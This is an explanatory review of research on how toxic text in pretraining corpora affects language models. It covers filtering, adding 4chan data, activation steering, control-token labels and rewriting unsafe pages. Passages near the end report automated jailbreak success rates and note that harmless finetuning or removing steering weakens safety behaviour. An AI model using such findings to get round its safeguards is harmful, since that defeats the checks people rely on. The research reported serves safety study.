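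Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the results, so a human check was important. They asked people to rate 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters for each continuation. The raters also found less toxicity after filtering, but they disagreed with Perspective more often about the outputs of the most strongly treated models. Most of the texts from those models that Perspective scored as likely toxic were false alarms. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model whose training data was filtered at 0.05, 30% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further at that point may mean teaching the model to avoid a subject.

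With the strictest filter, the model also predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The average prediction penalty rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on those with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. A classifier that used the model's internal activity to recognize toxic text also became slightly less accurate.

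Filtering made the model worse at predicting some text, including text about and by particular groups, which toxicity classifiers tend to rate as more toxic than it is. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, with a penalty of 3.41 for each, but filtering raised the penalty more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and their penalty rose the most. Tweets in African American English already had a higher penalty (5.53) than tweets in English associated with white Americans (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

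In human ratings of continuations of the same two kinds of tweets, average toxicity fell after filtering from 0.11 to 0.02 for African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the other group. So the filter made the model less abusive toward speakers of African American English but also less fluent in their language. Welbl and colleagues think a less biased classifier might avoid this trade-off.

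Checking the model's output reduced toxicity more than any of the training filters alone. The unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier accepted the first one it rated almost certainly harmless. This reduced the chance of toxic output to 0.31 for toxic prompts and 0.05 for non-toxic ones. Adding the strictest training filter lowered those figures to 0.08 and 0.01. For a company that can inspect every answer before a user sees it, filtering the corpus looks like a useful addition. The case for filtering the corpus is stronger for open-weight models, because users can switch off an output check.

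*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes an attempt to filter out harmful views instead of rude language. The researchers wrote sentences typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as a white supremacist slogan. They then used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to calculate how likely each sentence was to follow the opening of each document. The slogan is much more likely to follow the opening of a racist essay than that of a recipe, so a high probability is a reason to remove the document.

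Human reviewers judged that 9.4% of the documents this method marked for removal were harmful, compared with 0.7% of the others. But 83% of the marked documents were harmless, and another 6% discussed hateful views or argued against them. At the final threshold, the method removed only 3.7% of the corpus. Models with 355 million parameters trained on the remaining text had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered by a word list alone.

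### Removing words instead of documents

Critics object that filters discard much useful text along with the abuse, and results at DeepMind and Cohere support them. The best reply is that developers have been removing text in pieces that are far too large. Rathi and Radford use a classifier to mark individual unwanted tokens, and the rest of the document stays in the corpus. In one version, the model still reads the marked tokens as context, but they are excluded from the training loss. The other version also replaces them with a placeholder.

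A novel might contain the sentence "'Bakers are lazy fools,' said Tom, and he slammed the shop door." The first version would leave the insult in the text and let the model use it to predict the slammed door, without training the model to produce the insult.

Rathi and Radford tested the method on medicine, which they chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. It also removed much more medical knowledge. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice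 medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Toxic language may be harder to filter than medical text. Much medical vocabulary is rare outside medicine, while "lazy" and "fools" are everyday words, so a token classifier would need to use the rest of the sentence to identify which words to mark. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge earlier findings, including those of Longpre and colleagues, that models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text can be harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. Their own filtered models were not harder to train to refuse medical questions. Still, their experiment addresses the complaint about lost text better than anything in the older work on toxicity, in which filters removed nothing smaller than a whole document.

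### From small models to current ones

The toxicity experiments used models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion. The difference in size alone probably does not overturn the main finding. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-3 was almost exactly as likely to continue a harmless prompt with something toxic as a GPT-2 model about 1,400 times smaller. GPT-3's developers had designed its corpus to resemble GPT-2's, which fits the idea that the text matters more than the number of parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they also mention a risk that models which learn efficiently may pick up an unwanted ability from the few examples a filter misses.

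Post-training makes a bigger difference. The older experiments measured base models that continued a prompt for about twenty tokens, but most people now use models trained extensively to answer politely and refuse harmful requests. A filter that halves a base model's toxic output might make no visible difference after such training, or might matter only if someone attacks or finetunes the model. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but Beam had both a filtered corpus and intensive safety training, so this figure doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

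## The case for keeping toxic text

Developers who keep toxic text in a corpus argue that a model can't recognize abuse if it was never trained on any, and that online platforms need models that recognize abuse to moderate what people post. They also point out that books and the open web contain a lot of toxic text and a lot of the most useful training text, so a filter for toxic text will also remove some useful text.

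On this view, developers can reduce toxic output after pretraining. Longpre and colleagues cite several methods for doing so, and recommend that pretraining itself favor toxicity identification, the ability to recognize toxic text written by others. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and suggest adding toxic text on purpose, because it may make toxic output easier to suppress.

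### What a toxicity filter costs

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Besides ordinary Perspective filters, they tried an inverse filter that discarded the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

They tested the models in three ways. For toxic generation, they had each model continue prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and a second set of prompts that mention gender, race or religion, then scored the continuations with Perspective. For toxicity identification, they finetuned each model on labeled examples of hateful or offensive text and measured its AUC on new examples. For question answering, they finetuned each model on one large set of questions and tested it on 27 sets, on subjects from medicine to common sense. The table gives average percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

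| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops scores below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Perspective, 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Perspective, 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Perspective, 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

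Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by about a third. With harmless prompts, for example, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 42% to 30%. But question answering got 2.0% worse and identification 1.8% worse. (The conference version gives 2.7% for question answering, probably by mistake, as that is the figure for a threshold of 0.3.) The inverse filter produced the most toxic model in the table, but that model was also the best at identification and question answering, even though the filter had removed 8% of the corpus.

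The differences in identification are small. At a threshold of 0.5, AUC fell by 0.6 to 2.3 points out of 100, depending on the test. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, and their two sets of results for the model trained on all of C4 differ by 1.9 points on one test. A gap of a point or two on a single test could therefore be noise, so the steady decline from one threshold to the next is better evidence.

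The results also don't support the strongest version of the argument, that a model can't recognize abuse it has never seen. On Toxigen, a collection of subtly hateful statements about minority groups, the model filtered at 0.3 scored 90.2, compared with 91.1 for the unfiltered model. The gap was much larger on the last round of DynaHate, a set of hateful and harmless texts designed to be hard to classify, where the filtered model scored 75.6 and the unfiltered model 84.2. Every model had seen thousands of labeled examples during finetuning. It seems that a model can learn to recognize a good deal of abuse at that stage, and that earlier exposure helps mostly with the difficult cases.

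### Leaving out books

In a second experiment, Longpre and colleagues trained models on the Pile, leaving out one kind of source each time. The table shows six of the nine sources they removed. "OpenWeb" is a newer version of the OpenWebText corpus.

| Source left out | Share of the Pile | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −6.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
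| OpenWeb | 7% | −5.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |
| Academic papers | 13% | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +4.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Books and the two web sources contribute most to toxic output, but removing them also hurts the model's performance most. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should collect more books and more varied web text, and accept the toxicity that comes with them.

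Removing books may have made the model only slightly less toxic. Toxic generation fell by 6.2%, but that figure is an average of three changes: 1.7% on toxic prompts, 4.2% on harmless ones and 13% on prompts about gender, race and religion. The 13% fall accounts for most of the average, yet it is a drop from 4.6 to 4.0 toxic continuations per hundred, and the margins of error on those two rates overlap, so the average is weaker evidence than it appears.

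The losses look somewhat better supported. Identification got worse on all four test sets, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Question answering got worse mainly on common-sense questions (−6.5%) and questions from the web (−6.3%). Oddly, the model trained without books did 1.0% better on questions about books, though only one question set covered books.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of toxic passages in novels. The experiment removed all of the Pile's books, which include a large general collection with plenty of nonfiction. A model might lose common sense because it was trained on fewer stories, whether or not those stories contained toxic language.

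### How much is simply lost data

Any filter leaves less text, and training on less text usually makes a model worse. Longpre and colleagues concede that this may explain the fall in question-answering performance. They did train every model for the same number of steps, so the models given filtered text were trained for just as long, but on a smaller variety of text.

The amount of text removed can't be the whole explanation, because some larger cuts did no harm. Leaving out code and mathematics removed 19% of the Pile and barely changed question answering scores, while leaving out books removed 7% and lowered them by 2.7%. A quality filter that removed 27% of C4, slightly more than the toxicity filter removed at a threshold of 0.5, improved question answering by 1.2%.

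However, a quality filter makes a poor comparison because it is meant to remove bad text. A fairer test would remove the same amount of harmless text and check whether the model's performance dropped as much. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran this test on a much smaller scale. They used a corpus of 100 million words, about as much as a child might hear by the age of 13, and classified 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. They trained one model without those sentences and another without an equal number of harmless ones.

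The two models had equal scores on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge, slightly below those of a model trained on everything. In this experiment, toxic text was no more useful for those abilities than other text, and only removing toxic sentences substantially reduced the model's preference for stereotypes. If that holds for larger models, a developer with text to spare could replace what the filter removes and lose very little general ability. But Trhlik and colleagues didn't test whether the models could identify toxic language, the ability most likely to depend on having toxic text in the training data.

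The inverse filter's benefit is harder to explain by volume, since the model improved with less text. The filter may also have raised the quality of the corpus. Toxic documents in C4 tend to be longer and better written than average, so the least toxic documents, which the filter removed, may include many short, dull ones. Results from the quality filters offer some support for this. The strictest one removed more than half of C4 without regard to toxicity and improved identification by 1.8%, slightly more than the inverse filter did. Some of the benefit that Longpre and colleagues attribute to toxic text may therefore come from better writing.

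### Why toxic text might make a model easier to control

Li and colleagues start from the finding that post-training tends to bypass the parts of a model that produce toxic text without removing them. Supporters of filtering take this as a reason to keep toxic text out of the pretraining data, but Li and colleagues propose including it. They reason that if a model is going to have a concept of toxicity anyway, the concept should be clear enough for developers to find and counteract.

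The argument depends on how a model stores concepts. As the model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For instance, toxic text moves the point one way along a certain line, and harmless text moves it the other way. A model has more concepts, or features, than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles and some overlap.

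To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues give each feature *i* a direction **v**ᵢ of length 1 and define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other features *j*.

The product **v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. The absolute value means exactly opposite directions count as fully entangled, because a push along one still moves the point along the other.

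Three features in a plane make a simple example. If their lines are evenly spaced, they are 60 degrees apart and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead only 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from both, the entanglement of the third feature drops to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94. One concept can therefore have a fairly clean direction if others are close together.

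There is a limit to how well any arrangement can do. For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound says that the highest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43, so at least two features must overlap by that much.

Li and colleagues chose those numbers to match a toy model with four layers and a four-dimensional internal space. They trained it on sequences from three sources, each of which cycles through the same four symbols in its own order. Each source yields four sequences, one for each starting symbol, which makes twelve features in all. One source supplied less data than the other two. The team varied how much less and trained ten networks for each amount.

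Features from the well-represented sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the minimum. Features from the rare source were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward the same level as the amount of data from that source increased. By analogy, a model trained on clean text would have a toxicity direction that overlaps heavily with more common concepts, and adding toxic text would reduce that overlap.

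The analogy is loose because the toy network has so few dimensions. Li and colleagues put the internal space of their real model at 1,024 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the Welch bound never exceeds about 0.03, however many features the model has, so the formula alone gives little reason to expect crowding. The argument therefore needs evidence from a real model.

### Olmo-1B and 4chan

Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They combined clean text from C4 with posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, in a collection they treat as almost entirely toxic. 4chan made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus, and they trained two models at each share. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so no model lost clean text to make room for the posts, which is an advantage over the filtering experiments.

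General ability hardly changed as the share of 4chan in the pretraining data rose. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on MMLU. Toxicity identification improved as the share of 4chan rose, in line with the results of Longpre and colleagues.

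Li and colleagues then looked for toxicity inside the models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognize toxic text from a model's internal activity. They trained one probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier words, using 8,960 texts from Toxigen with human ratings.

Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than those on the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate, which mattered more for what came next. These results support the theory only indirectly, because probe accuracy measures how well a head separates toxic text from harmless text, while entanglement is how far the toxicity direction overlaps with other concepts.

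### Steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. The developer first uses probes to find the direction that separates toxic from harmless text in each attention head. Then, each time the model produces a token, a program adds a small push to the activity of selected heads:

new activity = old activity + α × (direction toward harmless text).

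Li and colleagues steered 30 heads, with the steering strength α set to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong).

Entanglement matters because it measures the side effects of pushing a model away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, for example, a push of 10 units away from toxicity also moves the model 8 units along the medical direction, and its writing about medicine may suffer. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. Less overlap should therefore let the developer push harder against toxicity without doing more damage.

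The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan. The middle columns give Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of two sets of prompts. The last column is the average prediction penalty on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model.

| Model | Steering | Toxigen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
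| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but even weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model. If the theory is right, the 4chan posts made toxic continuations more likely and also gave the model a more distinct toxicity direction for steering to act on.

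The advantage is much larger on Toxigen than on RealToxicityPrompts. On Toxigen, the weakly steered 4chan model did better than the strongly steered clean model and was damaged far less. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two models nearly tied: the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.3 with a penalty of 2.85, and the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 with a penalty of 2.88. Li and colleagues had trained their probes on text from Toxigen, so steering may work best on the hostility toward minority groups found there, which is also common on 4chan.

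Strong steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity on Toxigen to 2.6 but left it worse at predicting ordinary text than the unsteered clean model. Its penalty of 3.23 corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, nearly twice the clean model's 13.5.

With steering, the models' output became less toxic as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then more toxic again, although it stayed less toxic than that of the steered model trained only on clean data. Li and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps, beyond some point, the model's tendency to write like 4chan grows faster than the toxicity direction used for steering improves. They say that developers would have to find the best share by experiment, and that they chose 25% as a deliberate exaggeration.

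### Other ways of reducing toxic output

Developers mostly rely on methods other than steering, so Li and colleagues tried several of those to see whether the benefit depended on steering. Instructing the model to be respectful lowered the Toxigen score from 41.4 to 32.1 for the clean model and from 49.5 to 29.1 for the 4chan model. Two methods that label the toxicity of training text scored 22.0 and 19.0, better than instructions but worse than the 4chan model with weak steering.

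Ordinary finetuning on examples of good answers gained almost nothing from toxic pretraining. The Toxigen score after finetuning was 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the model with 10% 4chan. Direct preference optimization, the method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, gained much more:

| Share of 4chan | Toxigen | *RealToxicityPrompts* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 |
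| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 |

This is probably the most useful result in the paper for developers, because preference training is a standard part of building a chatbot. Preference training also caused little damage, with penalties between 2.70 and 2.75 at every share. The reduction is also large on *RealToxicityPrompts*, so a match between the probes and the test can't explain it.

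Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated jailbreak, which searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With so few requests, the difference between 46% and 38.5% could easily be due to chance.

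All of these gains depend on the later treatment staying in place. If the 4chan model were open-weight, users could run it without the steering, and it would then be more toxic than a model trained on clean text.

### Low-quality text at larger scale

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a broader argument against filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The filters removed non-English pages, pages with repeated passages and pages that did not read like normal prose. The strictest version kept only 2.1% of the text. The researchers then trained models of various sizes on each version, often going over the same text many times.

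The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, was worse at predicting three collections of cleaner text when trained on unfiltered web text than when trained on most of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters predicted those collections best when trained on the unfiltered text, provided training went on long enough.

Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the training data. Documents made of random strings did surprisingly little harm to the larger models. Extra web pages with their words shuffled eventually helped, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as normal text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that. The researchers suspect that large models have enough capacity to handle junk separately from good text, while small ones don't.

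These results seem to conflict with those of Longpre and colleagues, whose quality filters improved question answering. Much of the difference probably comes from the amount of training relative to the size of the corpus. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before training on unfiltered text gave better results, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. For 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would give better results only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the computing they give for the largest current training runs. Until then, they expect filtering to remain useful.

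Their experiments didn't test toxicity filters or toxic output, and included no post-training. They do weaken the argument that toxicity filters are needed because rough text makes a model less capable. The unsteered Olmo models also suggest that this argument is weak. Adding 10% 4chan data raised their prediction penalty only from 2.60 to 2.62, but it also raised their Toxigen score from 41 to 50. A model can easily tell shuffled words from an ordinary document, so it is unlikely to produce them in reply to a normal prompt. It may be more likely to produce insults, because an insulting post is fluent English and might follow almost any text.

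Mohri and colleagues themselves expect problems from text that looks good but trains a model to give the wrong answer, such as repeated statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. For a developer who wants polite replies, a fluent insult after an ordinary question is arguably this kind of wrong answer.

### From forum posts to novels

None of the models in these experiments on toxic text had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and we can't tell from Olmo-1B alone how the results change with size. A larger model has more dimensions and can learn a concept from fewer examples, so it might form a clear toxicity direction from the abuse already on the web. Extra toxic text would then bring little benefit. But a larger model might also make better use of the extra examples.

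Olmo's best results came with 10% or 15% toxic text, while most estimates put toxic pages at 2% to 5% of ordinary web corpora. Li and colleagues' results therefore support adding toxic text to a clean corpus more than they support switching off a filter, although their preference-trained models already improved at 5%.

The Olmo experiment used 4chan posts, so its results may be especially hard to extend to books. Forum users mostly insult each other in their own voices, with little surrounding text to show that anyone disapproves. In a novel, a character speaks the insult, and the next page may show the harm it did. A model might learn a sharper concept of toxicity from novels because it sees how people react to cruelty, or it might just as easily learn a vaguer one because the abuse is mixed with so much else. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with quarrels from fiction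 in place of the forum posts, and with the same amount of calm fiction as a control.

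## The case for keeping toxic text with labels, warnings or rewriting

A third group of researchers would keep toxic text in the corpus but add information about what it is. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that a model should learn from undesirable text without learning to imitate it. A developer can try to do this by putting a label in front of a toxic passage, adding a written warning, or rewriting the passage to explain what is wrong with it.

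### Control tokens

The simplest label is a control token, a marker before a training text that indicates what kind of text follows. Suppose 4% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic. A model that learns the corpus well will write toxic sentences about 4% of the time. If the developer puts a "bad" token before each toxic sentence and a "good" token before the others, the model learns separate probabilities for the text that follows each token. The developer can then start every output with "good".

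The result depends on the classifier that assigns the labels. If it misses a tenth of the toxic sentences, then 0.4% of the corpus is toxic text with a "good" token, alongside the 96% that is harmless. Even a model that learned the labels perfectly would still write toxic sentences at a rate of

0.004 / (0.96 + 0.004) ≈ 0.4%.

That is a tenth of the original rate, and the developer has not thrown away any text.

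The first test on GPT-2 had a much weaker result than this. In another version of their retraining experiment, called attribute conditioning, Gehman and colleagues placed a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token before each document in a random sample. When testing the model, they put the "non-toxic" token before every prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 outputs is toxic.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
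|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Attribute conditioning | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Blocking listed words in the output | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

Attribute conditioning, which labels each document with a single toxicity token, did no better than blocking GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of obscenities, and much worse than retraining it on only the least toxic documents. But GPT-2 had already finished pretraining without labels, so the tokens may have come too late. Labeling whole documents is also crude, since most sentences in a toxic document may be harmless.

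Google put control tokens marking toxicity into the pretraining corpus for its 2023 model PaLM 2. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), Google assigned the tokens with a fixed version of Perspective and labeled only part of the corpus. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the effect on toxicity as good. At least, Google found the method practical for a large model.

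### Labels in plain words

A label can also be written in ordinary English. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA tested such labels in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They cut a corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4.1% of all samples scored 0.5 or more. Of the 15 sources, BookCorpus2, the newer version of BookCorpus, had the highest share, at 18%. Gehman and colleagues compared sentences with whole documents, but these samples were all the same length, so they provide better evidence that novels score higher than web text.

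The team then trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, using two kinds of label:

- **A score.** The line "toxicity: 0.1" went before samples that scored below 0.1, and "toxicity: 0.5" before those that scored 0.5 or more.
- **An instruction or description.** One example was "This is a non-toxic post", and toxic samples had matching versions.

Samples with scores in between had no label. The team also left some clearly toxic and clearly harmless samples unlabeled so that the models would learn to handle ordinary text too. With the second method, about 65% of the samples had no label.

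For comparison, the team trained models on a filtered corpus, replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones to keep the amount of text the same. Filtering lowered the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic by an average of 17%, while the instruction method lowered it by 61%. Models trained with the instruction method also did as well as ordinary ones on general benchmarks and were 1.3% better at recognizing offensive language.

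The 61% reduction depends on putting a "non-toxic" instruction before each prompt. Without the instruction, the reduction was only about 7%, less than filtering achieved. The labels gave the developer a way to make the model less toxic, but anyone running an open-weight model could leave out the instruction or ask for toxic output instead.

Li and colleagues later tried the same two labeling methods on Olmo-1B, with less encouraging results. Their models improved greatly on Toxigen, but the toxicity score barely fell on *RealToxicityPrompts*, the source of Prabhumoye and colleagues' prompts. It went from 31.2 to 28.3 with score labels and to 30.1 with instruction labels. Li and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the outputs, whereas Prabhumoye and colleagues counted prompts with at least one bad result. Li and colleagues may also have labeled a clean corpus, in which case their models rarely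 saw the toxic label.

Li and colleagues object that adding artificial strings to training text distorts the language a model learns. Their figures give this some support. The average prediction penalty on ordinary web text was 2.71 with scores and 2.73 with instructions, compared with 2.60 for a model trained on clean text without labels.

### Labels on single sentences

Korbak and colleagues used the same idea on a finer scale. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, putting a "good" or "bad" token before every sentence depending on its score from Detoxify. They found this worked much better than using one token per document. Across 4,096 outputs generated without a prompt, the average toxicity score fell by more than 90%, from 0.0141 for an ordinary model to 0.0011 for one trained with these tokens.

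*Aligning language models with human preferences* compares labels with several other ways of using the same toxicity scores. One filtered out documents with a poor average score. Another, unlikelihood training, kept the toxic sentences but trained the model to give their words a lower probability. Two more gave extra weight to sentences with better scores. Labels offered the best balance between low toxicity and general ability, estimated by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's. Unlikelihood training was more resistant than labels to prompts designed to provoke toxic output.

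Korbak and colleagues also tested adding labels late, by pretraining a model without them and then finetuning it on labeled text for either 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens. Both versions remained more toxic than the model trained with labels from the beginning, even though 1.6 billion tokens is about half of the whole pretraining run. The late start is therefore a likely reason for the weak result on GPT-2.

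Detoxify both assigned the labels and graded the outputs, which raises the same doubt as using Perspective for both filtering and grading. It also scored each sentence separately, so in a novel, "'Bakers are lazy fools,' said Tom" would probably get a "bad" token, and a sentence about the shop door would get a "good" one. A model that starts every sentence with the "good" token would then tend to write Tom as someone who never insults anybody.

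A toxicity label also doesn't show whether the words are those of an author, a character or a hostile critic. A developer could add labels that give this context, such as "dialogue in a novel" or "quoted in order to criticize". The control tokens in CTRL, which mark sources such as Wikipedia, provide a little of this context. The experiments described here labeled only how toxic a text was, so they don't test whether labeling the context would help.

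### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the text itself. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using the higher of two classifiers' scores, and treated each unsafe page according to its score.

A language model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 as material for middle-school students, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. Each new version had to explain why the subject was sensitive. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses. The team then turned those dialogues into short articles on the moral point, which they called "moral education".

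They also inserted a special marker for potentially unsafe content at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length. After training, a search procedure called SafeBeam uses the marker to filter possible continuations as the model writes. It keeps several continuations at a time and calculates how likely the marker is to come next in each. It then drops the half where the marker is most likely and chooses among the rest in the usual way.

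The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and gave them all ordinary safety training, after which they all refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when the team finetuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to weaken safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after this finetuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
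|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers | about 8% |

The model trained on only the safest pages did worst. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. Timing also mattered, since the rate was about 30% when they used the markers only in finetuning. The treatments had little effect on general ability, and the models without markers averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine benchmarks.

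These results are about complying with harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about rude or hateful language. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test, which makes their benefit less surprising. Adding rewritten pages, the step most relevant to toxic text, reduced the rate from 43.8% to 33.6%. But the models trained without rewritten pages had no untreated unsafe pages either, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of covering more subjects.

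The method would work poorly on fiction. On the team's scale, "mild romantic situations" score 1 and a minor personal insult scores 2, so much popular fiction would qualify for rewriting as a lesson for twelve-year-olds. The rewriting instructions also require every sentence to be safe on its own. A villain's threat can't meet that standard, because its meaning depends on the rest of the scene. The rewritten text would contain plenty of disapproval but give a model little practice at using context to work out how an author means a passage.

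### When to introduce the treated text

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a model should train on safe text first and difficult subjects later (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They again trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 600 billion tokens. One model's training data included the rewritten pages and refusals from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of the run, and a fourth trained only on safe pages throughout. The researchers ran the experiment both with and without the special markers.

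The best time to introduce the treated text during training depended on how the model was used. With ordinary text generation, base models that started on it after 20% or 60% of the run were the safest, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. For models later finetuned on mathematics, introducing it at about 20% gave the best results. With SafeBeam, introducing it from the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

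Probes of the models' internal activity distinguished safe from harmful text most accurately in models that had seen markers from the start. Li and colleagues added 4chan posts to try to produce a clear internal direction. If labels can produce one too, developers may need to add less toxic text.

The four models also differed in general ability. Accuracy is in percent, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

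| Treated text begins | Average accuracy | Trivia questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2 | 12.7 | 7.4 |
| After 20% | 36.7 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| After 60% | 35.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Never | 36.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

The model trained on treated text from the start answered twice as many trivia questions correctly as the model trained without any. The rewritten pages may have preserved facts missing from the safe pages. But the advantage isn't consistent, because in the 2025 study trivia accuracy was slightly lower with rewritten pages (33.0%) than with safe pages alone (34.6%).

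Starting later also means the model sees less treated text. A model that starts at 20% of training has 480 billion tokens left, while one that starts at 60% has 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more treated text didn't consistently make the models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

### Rules for public-domain books

Arnett and colleagues designed their rules for Common Corpus, a large multilingual collection of public-domain text, mostly books and periodicals from the 18th and 19th centuries. Many of these contain views that were respectable at the time but are offensive now.

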